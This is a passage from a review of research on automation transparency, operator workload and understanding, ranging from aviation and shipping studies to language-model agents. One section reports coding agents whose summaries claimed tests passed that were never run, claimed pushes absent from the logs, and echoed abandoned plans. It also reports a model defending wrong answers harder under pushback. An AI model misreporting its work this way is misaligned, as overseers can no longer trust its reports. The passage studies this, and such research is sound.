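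The mismatch may come from how the researchers combined their measures. They used principal components analysis, which finds the main patterns in a set of measures, and compared the conditions' scores on those patterns. The sign of each pattern is arbitrary, so a higher score does not necessarily mean higher workload. Unless the published averages are wrong, the study gives little reason to hide the automation's workings from pilots.

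The case for voluntary handoff is stronger. Aviators scored about 0.84 on the comprehension questions when they made the changes themselves, compared with 0.64 when the program made them. One of these questions asked which tasks had been automated during the previous round. Someone who had made the changes would find this easier to remember, which fits Bainbridge's argument that people keep track of work by doing it. The projection questions are less relevant to confusion about software. One asked how many seconds remained until the next request to rate workload, which did not test whether the aviator could predict the automation.

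Neither the display nor the type of handoff clearly changed the aviators' ratings of trust. Aviators spent more time watching the automated fuel task under forced handoff, and Vogl and colleagues infer from this that forced handoff reduced trust. But aviators had good reason to watch a task that could return to them at any moment, whether or not they trusted the program.

### Navigators supervising a ship

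In shipping, some operators are to supervise vessels remotely. Van de Merwe's *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* describes how they would monitor the ship's autonomous systems, assist them and take over when necessary. An operator who takes over to avoid a collision has to know what the system has detected and how it will respond.

Van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings should display, then developed the design in workshops with five, according to the thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment that followed, which asked 34 navigators to interpret information from such a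 system and examined how transparency affected their situation awareness, workload and performance.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* includes this experiment among the studies of experts that generally found better performance with transparency. It also cites the experiment in advising care with transparency where decisions are urgent, such as in navigation.

### Advice on air traffic

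The evidence from air traffic control is thinner, partly because many participants were not controllers. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, tested an unusual kind of explanation in a tool like those the Federal Aviation Administration planned to give traffic managers, who reroute flights around bad weather. Their 16 participants worked at the agency's technical centre but had no experience of managing traffic, so the results belong with those of the student experiments.

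Participants had four minutes to choose new routes for five flights while also answering messages and reporting congestion. The tool recommended one or three routes for each flight, and its recommendations were sometimes good and sometimes poor. Before starting, half of the participants learned how the tool's two algorithms had been developed and for which direction of traffic each was reliable, but not why the tool had recommended a particular route.

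When there were few messages and reports, the two groups chose equally good routes. When there were many, the group that knew when to rely on the tool chose better routes (p = 0.010). Woroch and colleagues suggest that people with time to spare could compare the routes themselves, so they did not need to know how reliable the tool was. Participants had also learned this kind of explanation beforehand, so it took no attention during the task. However, each group had only eight people, and the difference between the groups over all the scenarios was not significant (p = 0.089).

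According to Sadler and colleagues, an experiment by Goritzlehner and others found that transparency had no effect on trust in software that advises controllers on how to keep two aircraft apart. In a thesis, Westin (2017) studied whether controllers accept such advice more readily when the software explains it, or when it matches their own way of solving the problem, which Westin calls "strategic conformance". Controllers may prefer different solutions that can both be safe, such as turning one aircraft behind the other or changing its altitude.

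Matching advice to the way a controller usually solves problems could prevent needless disagreements and make the software easier to predict. But a controller who accepts a familiar solution does not necessarily understand how the software reached it. Matching could also make errors harder to catch, because controllers would be most easily convinced by advice that repeated their own mistakes.

### What seafarers want and fear

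Surveys can show what operators think of such software before they have used it. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports a survey of seafarers that ran from December 2025 to April 2026. Participants saw images of two encounters between ships, one simple and one in dense traffic. They then saw the same situations with the decision of a "maritime assistant" and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. The assistant was always right. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half of these were captains or officers of the watch, and some were students.

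Respondents tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but they were neutral on whether they could trust it. Their trust was the same in dense traffic as in the simple encounter. Most said the output was easy to understand and had not changed what they intended to do.

In their comments, respondents hoped the assistant would save time, help officers keep track of the situation and give younger ones confidence. They worried about faulty sensors and jammed or falsified satellite positions. They also feared that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic for themselves, and one wrote that an officer "would stop thinking by himself".

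Seafarers quoted in Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) gave similar reasons for their doubts. They wanted to be able to take manual control and thought ships would still need people on board for unforeseen events. One predicted, "As things become automated, personnel will be much less engaged and know less". Another said crews were already too small to handle a crisis.

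**These attitudes are not evidence that respondents understood the assistant.** Those who found its output easy to understand did not have to explain its decision or predict its next one. Jirak and colleagues compared respondents' descriptions of the traffic with a captain's interpretation and found that they mostly agreed, but this tested seamanship rather than understanding of the assistant. The fear of losing skills is only a prediction, although the respondents know the work well and Bainbridge predicted the same.

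The surveys are more useful for learning what operators want a display to include. A seafarer who worries about false satellite positions needs to know where the assistant got its data and whether readings from other sensors match, which scores for speed and rudder do not show.

### How professionals differ from students

None of these studies gave professionals and students the same task, so comparisons between the two groups are rough. Students usually accept or reject one recommendation at a time, while experts in simulators often supervise automation that is already acting. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* points out that experts probably differ from novices in motivation as well as skill.

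Knowing why something failed may help experts more than beginners. Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, had 45 people from a broad population play a fishing game modelled on the work of a US Navy patrol aircraft's crew. When a drone could not carry out an order, the least transparent version reported only an error, while the most transparent one gave the cause, such as running out of the right bait. The extra information raised the players' workload without improving their awareness or their catch. But the nuclear operators reported better awareness when they heard why equipment had failed. They would know what else in the plant depended on that equipment, so they could infer more from the reason than a beginner could. However, the tasks were so different that expertise may not be the main explanation.

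Experts also have their own ways of solving a problem. When the NASA pilots described how they choose a diversion airport in an emergency, the most important factors included whether it had services for their airline. The program's main factors, such as weather, distance and runway length, did not include those services. Two experts who tried the scenarios beforehand also wanted to change the weight the program gave each factor. A pilot who rejected its recommendation might therefore have had a good reason that the program could not take into account.

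This makes misuse and disuse harder to count than in the student experiments, where the researchers set the rules and knew the right answer. It also gives explanations another purpose, which is to show pilots what they and the program disagree about. If the program lists its reasons, a pilot can see that it did not consider the airline's services. Without the reasons, the pilot cannot tell whether the program left something out or detected a danger that the pilot missed.

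Professionals are hard to recruit, and small samples are a particular problem for studying rare mistakes. Suppose researchers gave each of *n* pilots one wrong recommendation and all of them rejected it. If *p* is the true proportion of such pilots who would accept it, the chance of this result is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If none of 12 pilots accepted the bad advice, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 22% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit). With 34 participants, the limit is about 8%, which is still high if the mistake could sink a ship.

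Most participants also had little time to get used to the software. The Army aviators used each combination of display and handoff for ten minutes, after some short practice runs. On the Perseverance mission, an expert on the new planner worked alongside the operators for about six months.

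## Reviews of the transparency studies and the problem of measuring confusion

An experiment with 12 pilots can easily miss an effect that would show up across a dozen similar experiments. Several reviewers have therefore combined the results of transparency studies. They mostly find that operators make better decisions when software shows more of its reasoning, but they disagree about whether designers can expect the same improvement from a new system. The reviews contain less evidence on confusion because few of the original experiments measured it.

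### Seventeen experiments out of 1,714 search results

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for peer-reviewed articles published between 2000 and the first days of 2021. They removed 139 duplicates from 1,714 results, screened the remaining titles and abstracts, read 59 articles in full and kept 17. Each compared different degrees of transparency in a safety-critical task and measured situation awareness, workload or performance. The earliest was from 2014. About half concerned military tasks, and the number of participants ranged from 10 to 176.

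| Outcome with more transparency | Better | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness (9 studies) | 5, on at least one measure | 4 | 0 |
| Workload | Lower in 4 | The other studies that reported it | Higher in 2 |
| Accuracy in judging the software's proposals (4 studies) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Time to respond to proposals (4 studies) | Faster in 2 | 1 | Slower in 1 |

The results for awareness are less favourable than the count suggests. Of the five studies that found an improvement, one found it on one measure but not on another, and the study of nuclear crews found it in only one of three experiments. A third study, of people monitoring a robot squad member, reported better comprehension and projection but gave no overall result. The other two came from a single team working on uninhabited aircraft.

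The two increases in workload are also hard to interpret. In one study, people looked at the display longer each time. In the other, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical effort, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading.

Five of the 17 studies measured awareness, workload and performance together. In three of them, performance improved without a loss of awareness or a rise in workload. One of these was the nuclear study, though crews in its third experiment detected fewer deviations. In the fourth study, transparency raised workload without improving awareness or performance, and in the fifth it had no effect on any of the three measures. Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency helps most when operators judge proposals or supervise software and can step in, but the results are unclear when operators only watch.

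Counting results in this way gives an experiment with 10 participants as much weight as one with 176. It also treats a non-significant result as if it showed no effect. If transparency improved awareness by half a standard deviation, an experiment with 15 people in each of two groups would have only about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference. The four studies that found no significant effect on awareness therefore do not contradict the other five. For the same reason, the many non-significant results for workload do not establish that transparency does not increase it.

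None of the 17 studies tested coactive design. The review is therefore mostly evidence about richer displays and messages, not about building common ground.

### Why the syntheses disagree

Two earlier reviews covered only five experiments each, and only two experiments appeared in both. According to Van de Merwe and colleagues, the review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft (2020) found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately, possible evidence that it improves awareness, and a possible increase in workload, based on pupil size in one study. The review by Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson judged the evidence for the main models of transparency incomplete or inconclusive.

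Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, showed how much results varied between similar experiments. In one, trust rose only when the software displayed its uncertainty. In another, trust rose when the software showed its reasoning, and adding uncertainty did not raise it further. Only one of the report's five studies measured situation awareness, which improved when the software showed its reasons and the outcomes it predicted, but not when it also showed its uncertainty.

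Unlike a count, a meta-analysis estimates the average size of an effect. The largest on this subject is *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023). *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports that the meta-analysis found a large effect of transparency on accuracy and a medium effect on speed. Situation awareness also improved, and people depended on the software more, which is a benefit only where the software is better than the operator.

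Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, puts the number of studies in that meta-analysis at 81 and reaches a much more sceptical conclusion from a stricter selection. Of 46 eligible experiments, 30 measured task performance and only 12 measured situation awareness. To compare similar experiments, Rajabiyazdi grouped them by how many types of information the transparent display added. *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* reports that the ten experiments in one group do not allow the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average. The analysis had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

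Ten experiments give a less precise average than 81, which may explain part of the disagreement. Another part may come from what each reviewer wants to know. The average effect across past studies can be clearly positive while the effect in the next system remains very uncertain. If *μ* is the average effect, *SE* its standard error and *τ* the standard deviation of the true effects between studies, the likely range for a new study is approximately

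$$\mu \pm t\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

where *t* depends on the number of studies. Take an invented example with ten studies, an average effect of 0.5, a standard error of 0.2 and a *τ* of 0.5. The average is probably between about 0.1 and 0.9, so transparency helps on average. But the range for a new system, with *t* at 2.3, runs from about −0.7 to 1.7, which includes substantial harm. A designer needs the second range, and it stays wide however many studies reviewers add, unless they can explain why the effects differ.

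Tatasciore and colleagues avoided much of this variation by pooling six of their group's experiments, all on versions of the two-vehicle task. As in the separate experiments, people with the fuller display accepted more correct advice but did not reject more wrong advice. They also reported less workload and trusted the program more. This is the most consistent evidence available, but it comes from one research group and one task.

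*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled a different set of studies, of automation that shifts tasks between people and software during the work. Workload fell reliably and performance improved moderately. The analysis also covered safety, trust and learning, but not whether operators understood what the software was doing. It therefore supports the claim that software can reduce workload, but does not test the claim that it increases confusion.

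### What counts as transparency

Engineers use "transparency" in two opposite senses, as Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) explain in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for Idaho National Laboratory. In human factors, a system is transparent if operators can see and follow what it is doing. In fields such as remote control and computer networks, a transparent system is one that people use without noticing it. MCAS on the 737 MAX was transparent in this second sense, since it worked silently and the crew manual did not mention it. Such a design can also be sensible. Electronic stability control in cars corrects a skid without informing the driver, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to change that.

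Decision-support designs differ in how much of the software an operator can see inside. A glass box shows the software's inner workings, and a black box shows only its inputs and outputs. A translucent box gives a useful but limited view, such as a simplified reason for the output of a system too complex to follow in full. Replacing a black box with a translucent one is a different change from replacing a translucent box with a glass one, but a reviewer may count both as an increase in transparency.

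Some definitions of transparency refer to the operator instead of the display. Bhaskara describes transparency as the operator's awareness of what the software does and intends. Under this definition, a display that confuses every operator is not transparent, so the claim that transparency improves understanding is true by definition. To test the claim, researchers have to define transparency by what the software shows.

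The SAT model does define it that way, but designers have applied the model inconsistently. Skraaning and colleagues found the same kind of content assigned to different levels in different displays, even among those from the laboratory that created the model.

All 17 studies in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues made the software more transparent by adding to what it already showed, so the fullest display differed from the sparsest in both the amount and the kind of information. If people do worse with the fullest display, the last item added may have misled them, or they may have had too much to read.

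An extra level of transparency may also add almost no new information. In one study, a robot reported that it had seen an obstacle and was turning, and the more transparent version added that it was turning to avoid a collision. Most people could have guessed that reason, so it is unsurprising that awareness did not improve. Researchers could separate the effect of the kind of information from the effect of its amount by showing one group reasons, another predicted outcomes, a third both and a fourth neither, and adding neutral text to make the displays equally long.

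### Four ways to measure confusion

Even if researchers defined transparency consistently, they would still have to measure its effect on confusion. Most of the experiments recorded accuracy, trust or situation awareness, none of which shows whether operators can follow the software.

Trust is an especially poor substitute for a measure of understanding. Pharmer and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which people who trusted automation more were not significantly more likely to depend on it, and changes in the automation's reliability affected trust more than twice as strongly as dependence. If trust ratings do not predict how people use software, they are unlikely to show how well people understand it.

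Researchers have at least four more direct measures, which the two-vehicle task can illustrate.

| Measure | Example | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | "How well did you understand the program?" | Whether operators feel confused | People may not know what they have misunderstood |
| Probes during the task | The screen goes blank: which hazards has the program counted? | Whether they know what it is doing | Questions interrupt the work and may prompt people to look |
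| Explaining a past decision | Why did it prefer vehicle 1? | Whether they know why | People can repeat the display or invent a plausible reason |
| Predicting the next action | Which vehicle will it recommend here? | Whether they know what it will do next | People can predict correctly by solving the task themselves |

Asking people to predict a program's recommendations can overstate how well they understand it. If the program recommends the better vehicle in 80% of missions, someone who always picks the better vehicle will predict 80% of its recommendations without knowing anything about the program. The informative missions are those where the program makes a characteristic mistake, such as ignoring one type of hazard, because only someone who understands the program has a reason to expect the mistake.

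Operators' explanations need a similar check, since an operator who says that the program preferred vehicle 1 because of a storm may just have read this on the screen. A follow-up question, such as whether the recommendation would change if the storm moved ten miles east, is harder to answer by repeating the display.

Two measures of situation awareness can give different results for the same display. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people checked software's proposals for a mission combining a helicopter with uninhabited aircraft. The fuller display added symbols for the software's reasons, predicted outcomes and uncertainty. With this display, situation awareness improved on SAGAT, in which participants answer factual questions while the simulation is frozen, but not on SART, a self-rating questionnaire. If the researchers had used only SART, the study would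 have counted as a null result, and the total for awareness would have been four improvements and five null results.

People can also overrate what they have learned. Rajabiyazdi cites a 2019 study by Adhikari and others in which people reported understanding the software's reasoning better when it disclosed more information, but performed worse. Their reports alone would have made the added information seem helpful.

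SAGAT and SART both measure operators' awareness of the situation, so even when they agree, they do not show whether operators are confused about the software. Even in the vehicle experiments that asked about the accuracy of the program's information, a participant could spot a wrong number without being able to say how the program weighed it.

### An experiment that could detect a trade-off

To test all three claims about workload, confusion and performance, an experiment would need at least three conditions: no aid, an aid that gives only its recommendation, and the same aid with a way to learn its reasons. Comparing the first two would show whether the aid reduces workload and understanding. Comparing the second and third would show whether access to the reasons helps, and comparing the first and third would show whether it restores the understanding people had lost. A fourth condition,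 in which operators can question the aid, would distinguish the effect of an exchange from that of a fuller display.

People working without an aid cannot explain the aid's decision, so the main questions must be ones that participants in every condition can answer. After randomly selected decisions, researchers could hide the screen and ask why the chosen option was better than the alternative, and what change in the situation would reverse the choice. In the conditions with an aid, they could then ask what the aid had taken into account and what it would recommend in a new case. Participants should not know in advance which decisions they will be asked about, and the questions should come only after a decision so that they don't influence it.

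Studies must include cases where the aid is wrong, and they should report misuse and disuse separately. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* argues that workload rises suddenly when something unexpected happens and the operator cannot understand the automation. An aid could therefore save effort for most of a session but demand far more in a few critical minutes, and an average for the session would hide this. Researchers should use ratings and a secondary task to measure workload separately during routine work and failures.

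The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose everyone works in every condition, and that the typical difference between two conditions is 0.3 times as large as its standard deviation across people. About 120 participants would give a 90% chance of detecting it. But a trade-off consists of at least two differences, such as lower workload and greater confusion. If the tests are independent, the chance of detecting both is

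$$0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$$

If two independent tests each have the 80% chance of detecting a real effect that researchers commonly aim for, the chance that both succeed is only 64%. The study of Army aviators by Vogl and colleagues measured workload, awareness and performance together, but with 24 participants it had a 90% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least about 0.7 on the same scale.

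Few employers could release 120 pilots or plant operators for one experiment, but several simulator centres could run the same protocol with 20 or 30 people each and pool the results. This would also avoid the differences in displays and measures that make the existing studies hard to combine.

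## Studies of language-model assistants and agents that report on their own work

A language model can answer an operator's questions in ordinary words and try again if the first answer doesn't address the question, which very little of the software described so far could do. Many models now also work as agents, programs that carry out a task by issuing a series of commands, such as opening a file or running a test, and then write a summary of what they did. Such a summary looks like the explanation that the rover planners wanted from MAPGEN and the confirmation that Don never got from his file system.

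A language model generates its account of a decision the same way it generates any other text, so the account may not reflect how it reached the decision. A nogood in MAPGEN was hard to read, but it listed constraints that really did conflict. In the afternoon-planning study, a language model only translated between people and a conventional planner, so the explanations were still based on the planner's calculations. An agent that describes its own work usually has no such planner to base its explanations on.

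Questioning a model may not expose its mistakes. Walsh, writing for MIT Sloan, describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to check GPT-4's output while solving a problem. The model defended its answers more intensely the harder they pushed back. The article recommends checking the output outside the chat.

Most of the evidence on these systems comes from assigned tasks that only resemble operational work, though some involved professionals. The main exception is an analysis of coding agents that developers used on their own projects.

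### What agents leave out of their reports

Software developers often give a coding agent a job, do something else, and then read its summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with what the agents had done, using a public collection of 5,851 sessions containing 355,942 commands. The software that runs each agent logs its commands automatically, so the log does not depend on what the agent writes.

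A language model split each summary into claims. Fixed rules then matched each claim to at most one command in the log, and the model did the matching where the rules failed. On average, the claims matched 9.4% of a session's commands. In a second test, a language model read only the summary and listed the types of action the summary implied, such as reading a file, editing one or running a program. These lists scored an average of 0.20 against the logs, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and invented actions.

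Both figures largely reflect how short the summaries are. The median session had 59 commands and the median summary had four claims. Since each claim could match only one command, four claims could cover at most 7% of such a log. The second measure has a similar limit. A reader who inferred four actions from the summary, all of them correct, would score only

$$\frac{2 \times 4}{4 + 59} \approx 0.13$$

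A summary could therefore contain everything a developer needs and still score poorly on both measures. A more useful measure would be how often summaries mention the most important commands, such as the 1,148 in this collection that looked irreversible (for example, deleting a folder and its contents).

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also conclude that the summaries lean towards outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed". Their counts support this only in part, because 63% of the claims described an action and 32% an outcome. More worryingly, one summary stated that all tests passed, although the agent had only searched the test files, not run any tests. Another stated that the agent had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no command to do so.

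To check the language model's matching, a person compared 99 claims with the logs and found support for 36. The model had found support for 66, including 37 that the person rejected. The researchers chose these claims to cover the model's different verdicts, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how often summaries are wrong. The disagreement does suggest that a second language model may be too lenient to check an agent's report. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts on whether claims were true.

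Summaries also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. A developer who read the plan and then the summary could easily miss the change. Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers measured it. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the summary cannot match the plan better than it matches the log. But when the plan and the log differ, the summary could match either one better, and in the sessions that departed furthest from their plans, it usually matched the plan better.

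The summaries were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a developer can't tell from an incomplete summary that something has gone wrong. The study did not measure what developers understood from the summaries, or how often they also read the log or the code.

### People who check and still miss the fault

Developers who look beyond the summary may still check the wrong things. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw agents at work. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. As with the life-support students, who opened the right readings without taking them in, apparent diligence did not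 ensure that they found the problem.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper, argues that users who repeatedly have to approve an agent's next step tire and stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) bears more directly on the trade-off between saved work and lost understanding. Participants who led the work produced less complete notebooks than those who left more to the AI, but understood the result better. Participants chose how much to delegate, so part of the difference may come from who chose to delegate more. One experienced data scientist said that in daily work, "we just look at the summaries", but that with an unfamiliar dataset they would work more manually at first.

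### Showing people the choices they left to the agent

A short request leaves many choices open, and an agent usually makes them without asking. Someone who asks for a website to organise a potluck dinner may not think to say how many dishes the guests will need, so the agent picks a formula to calculate the number. The user may find out only when the site is finished, if at all.

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, a Google DeepMind study, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a way to show users the choices an agent makes that their request had not specified, while the agent is still working. They built Sidecar, a second chat window beside the agent's own. A language model reads the agent's work as it appears and lists these choices, with the code or other evidence for each. It also suggests ideas to explore. The user can ask Sidecar questions, but Sidecar cannot change the agent's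 work.

Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short promotional videos and half built small web applications. They were professionals using commercial tools, but the researchers set the tasks and the participants had little stake in the results.

| Median rating, out of 7 | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
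| Considering alternatives they would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Six participants discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One of them realised from Sidecar what kind of game the agent was building and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same participant had understood what the agent was doing only after seeing the finished interface. In grounding terms, the list of decisions gave users evidence of how the agent had interpreted the request, early enough for them to correct it.

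The extra mental demand had several sources. Participants welcomed having to think about the task, but they also had to work out how Sidecar's suggestions related to what the agent was doing. Suggestions about steps too far ahead were especially tiring. Users were also happy to leave some decisions to the agent. A designer with no coding background, for example, did not want to hear about an algorithm but did want to know where the agent had got its spacing and fonts.

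The researchers did not measure whether participants deferred less to the agent, or whether they could explain or predict its decisions. The study compared Sidecar with having no extra window, so some of the benefit may have come from having somewhere to draft ideas while waiting. Participants spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it, which alone could make them feel more involved. Many said they watched Sidecar instead of the agent's code, so they might have been less likely to notice an important decision that Sidecar failed to list.

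### Fluent explanations and stated probabilities

Language models write explanations that are easy to read whether or not the answer is right. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, compared such explanations with showing the probability that the model assigned to each possible answer. University students solved ten visual puzzles or ten questions like those in the US law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers chose each set so that the AI got six items right and four wrong. Each row below covers 20 students.

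| Task and form of help | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles, stated probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT questions, written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT questions, stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

To correct a wrong answer, students had to reject the AI's answer and also find the right one. With 20 students and four wrong answers each, the two percentages for the visual puzzles are 13 and 30 corrections out of 80.

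The first version of the paper concluded that, on the visual puzzles, explanations substantially reduced people's ability to recover from the AI's errors and probabilities significantly improved it. But it gave the same test statistic (50.55) for recovery as for overall accuracy, which suggests a copying error. The revised version gives p = .055 for the difference in recovery rates (16.2% versus 37.5%), just above the usual .05 threshold, and treats the difference as a description of this sample. It has a more cautious title, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, and concludes that no form of help was consistently best.

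The order was reversed on the LSAT questions, where explanations gave the best results on every measure in the table. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easier to compare with a written question than with a pattern of shapes. This fits the experiments in which showing reasons helped mainly when people could check them. The probabilities were also less useful on the LSAT questions, because the model often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer. The two tasks differed in several ways, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

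iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study closer to operational work, in which evaluators screened real submissions to a competition for social projects run through MIT Solve. A language model's recommendations improved their decisions when it gave no explanation. When it added a written explanation, the evaluators followed it more often but decided no better than without AI. The submissions were text, so explanations do not reliably help even when the task is verbal. An LSAT question has a correct answer that a good argument can reveal, whereas the promise of a social project is harder to verify.

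### A puzzle that requires common ground

These experiments test advice that people can only accept or reject. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied the exchange between partners, using a puzzle that neither can solve alone. The Helper sees a target pattern of four blocks and has to describe each one so that the Worker can pick it out from 24 similar-looking pieces. The same target pieces return in later rounds, so partners can develop short names for them, as pairs of people do in classic studies of conversation.

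In the first study with the benchmark, people worked with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was sometimes the Helper and sometimes the Worker. The researchers varied whether the Helper could see the Worker's board. They judged common ground partly by whether the partners placed the right pieces, because a language model can repeat its partner's wording without any shared understanding. The study reproduced some findings from pairs of people but also found clear differences. When the Helper could not see the board, the AI Worker rarely asked for clarification or expressed doubt, and the human Helpers made few attempts to correct it.

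In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the same researchers studied cases where a description could fit several pieces. They asked three OpenAI models separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one. The models' stated uncertainty rose as instructions became vaguer, but it hardly changed when the set contained similar pieces, even though similar pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. The models also rarely acted on this uncertainty. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after only 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 after 16.7%, with GPT-5.5, the newest of the three, in between.

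The researchers then showed 210 people recordings of these exchanges and asked them to judge the Worker's choices as the Helper would. People who saw only the Worker's original message accepted 78% of its wrong choices and did no better than chance at telling right choices from wrong ones. The messages often just repeated the Helper's words, which had much the same effect as the "Got it" replies from the robot learning names. When the message described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about the wrong choices, people accepted only 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

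That result is close to a best case, because the researchers knew which choices were wrong and added doubt only to those. In another version, they added it where the model's stated uncertainty was high. That uncertainty was only slightly better than chance at identifying errors, and the expressions of doubt could do more harm than good. A precise description, such as "the pink piece with two spirals", lets the Helper notice a mistake even if the Worker has no doubt about its choice.

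The benchmark tests common ground more directly than most experiments with decision aids, but the puzzle is very different from operational work. Participants in the second study only watched recordings, so they never found out whether asking a question would have repaired the misunderstanding.

### When both partners rely on the same evidence

Shared understanding can have a drawback. If a doctor and an AI both suspect pneumonia after looking at the same X-ray, their agreement is weaker confirmation than if one of them had used a blood test. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows with a mathematical model that people who overlook this can make worse decisions with an AI than alone. Zewe presented the work for MIT News in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (November 2026).

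In the model, a person has to choose between two answers, and the person and the AI each have some pieces of evidence, or cues. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Someone who ignores the overlap treats all of the AI's evidence as new, and so counts the shared cues twice.

Suppose all the cues are equally strong. The person has ten, and the AI has five, of which four are the same as the person's. If *w* is the weight the person gives to each cue, their decision is as accurate as if they had weighted the following number of cues equally:

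$$\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

Without the AI, the person has 10 cues. If they recognise the overlap, they gain the one new cue and have 11. If they ignore the overlap, they give seven cues a weight of 1 and four cues a weight of 2, which leaves them with the equivalent of 15²/23, or about 9.8, cues. This is slightly worse than working alone, even though the AI contributed a new cue.

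Double-counting does little harm in this version of the model. However many cues overlap, the person loses at most a ninth of their own evidence, which lowers accuracy by no more than about 1.4 percentage points. The loss can be larger if the person gives the AI's evidence more weight than their own. A person who sees that the AI agrees may also stop looking for further evidence, and the model leaves out this harm.

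Giving the AI too little weight can protect people who ignore the overlap. Kong and colleagues fitted their model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with one of two language models. The participants gave the AI's evidence about 0.285 of its proper weight. At that weight, the person in the example would have the equivalent of 10.3 cues, slightly more than they had alone.

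In ChatBench, AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, and the stronger model, GPT-4o, would have done better alone than with the person. The overlap in evidence was too small to show clearly whether people recognised it. Harm from shared evidence is therefore a theoretical prediction that the researchers did not observe.

There is some evidence that professionals double-count information that they and an AI both have. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes an experiment in which radiologists saw an AI's assessments. On average this did not make them more accurate, although the AI was more accurate than most of them. They did better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same MIT group, cites the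 experiment as evidence that people treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know. The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight in general, so double-counting was only part of the problem.

The result limits the case for giving the operator and the software all the same information. In the Mars landing experiment, people who saw the conditions behind the computer's plan agreed with it more often before they had seen its advice. That is useful if the conditions are correct, but if they include a faulty reading, the operator and the software will probably make the same mistake. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes research by Moehring suggesting that a slightly weaker AI can sometimes improve a team more than a stronger one, if it was trained on information the person does not already have.

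But the model also supports one kind of common ground. People in the model who know how much evidence they share with the AI, and weight that shared evidence correctly, never do worse than they would alone. A display could therefore list the sources behind a recommendation and mark those the operator has already seen. An operator who needs an independent check could also make a judgement before seeing the recommendation or its reasons.
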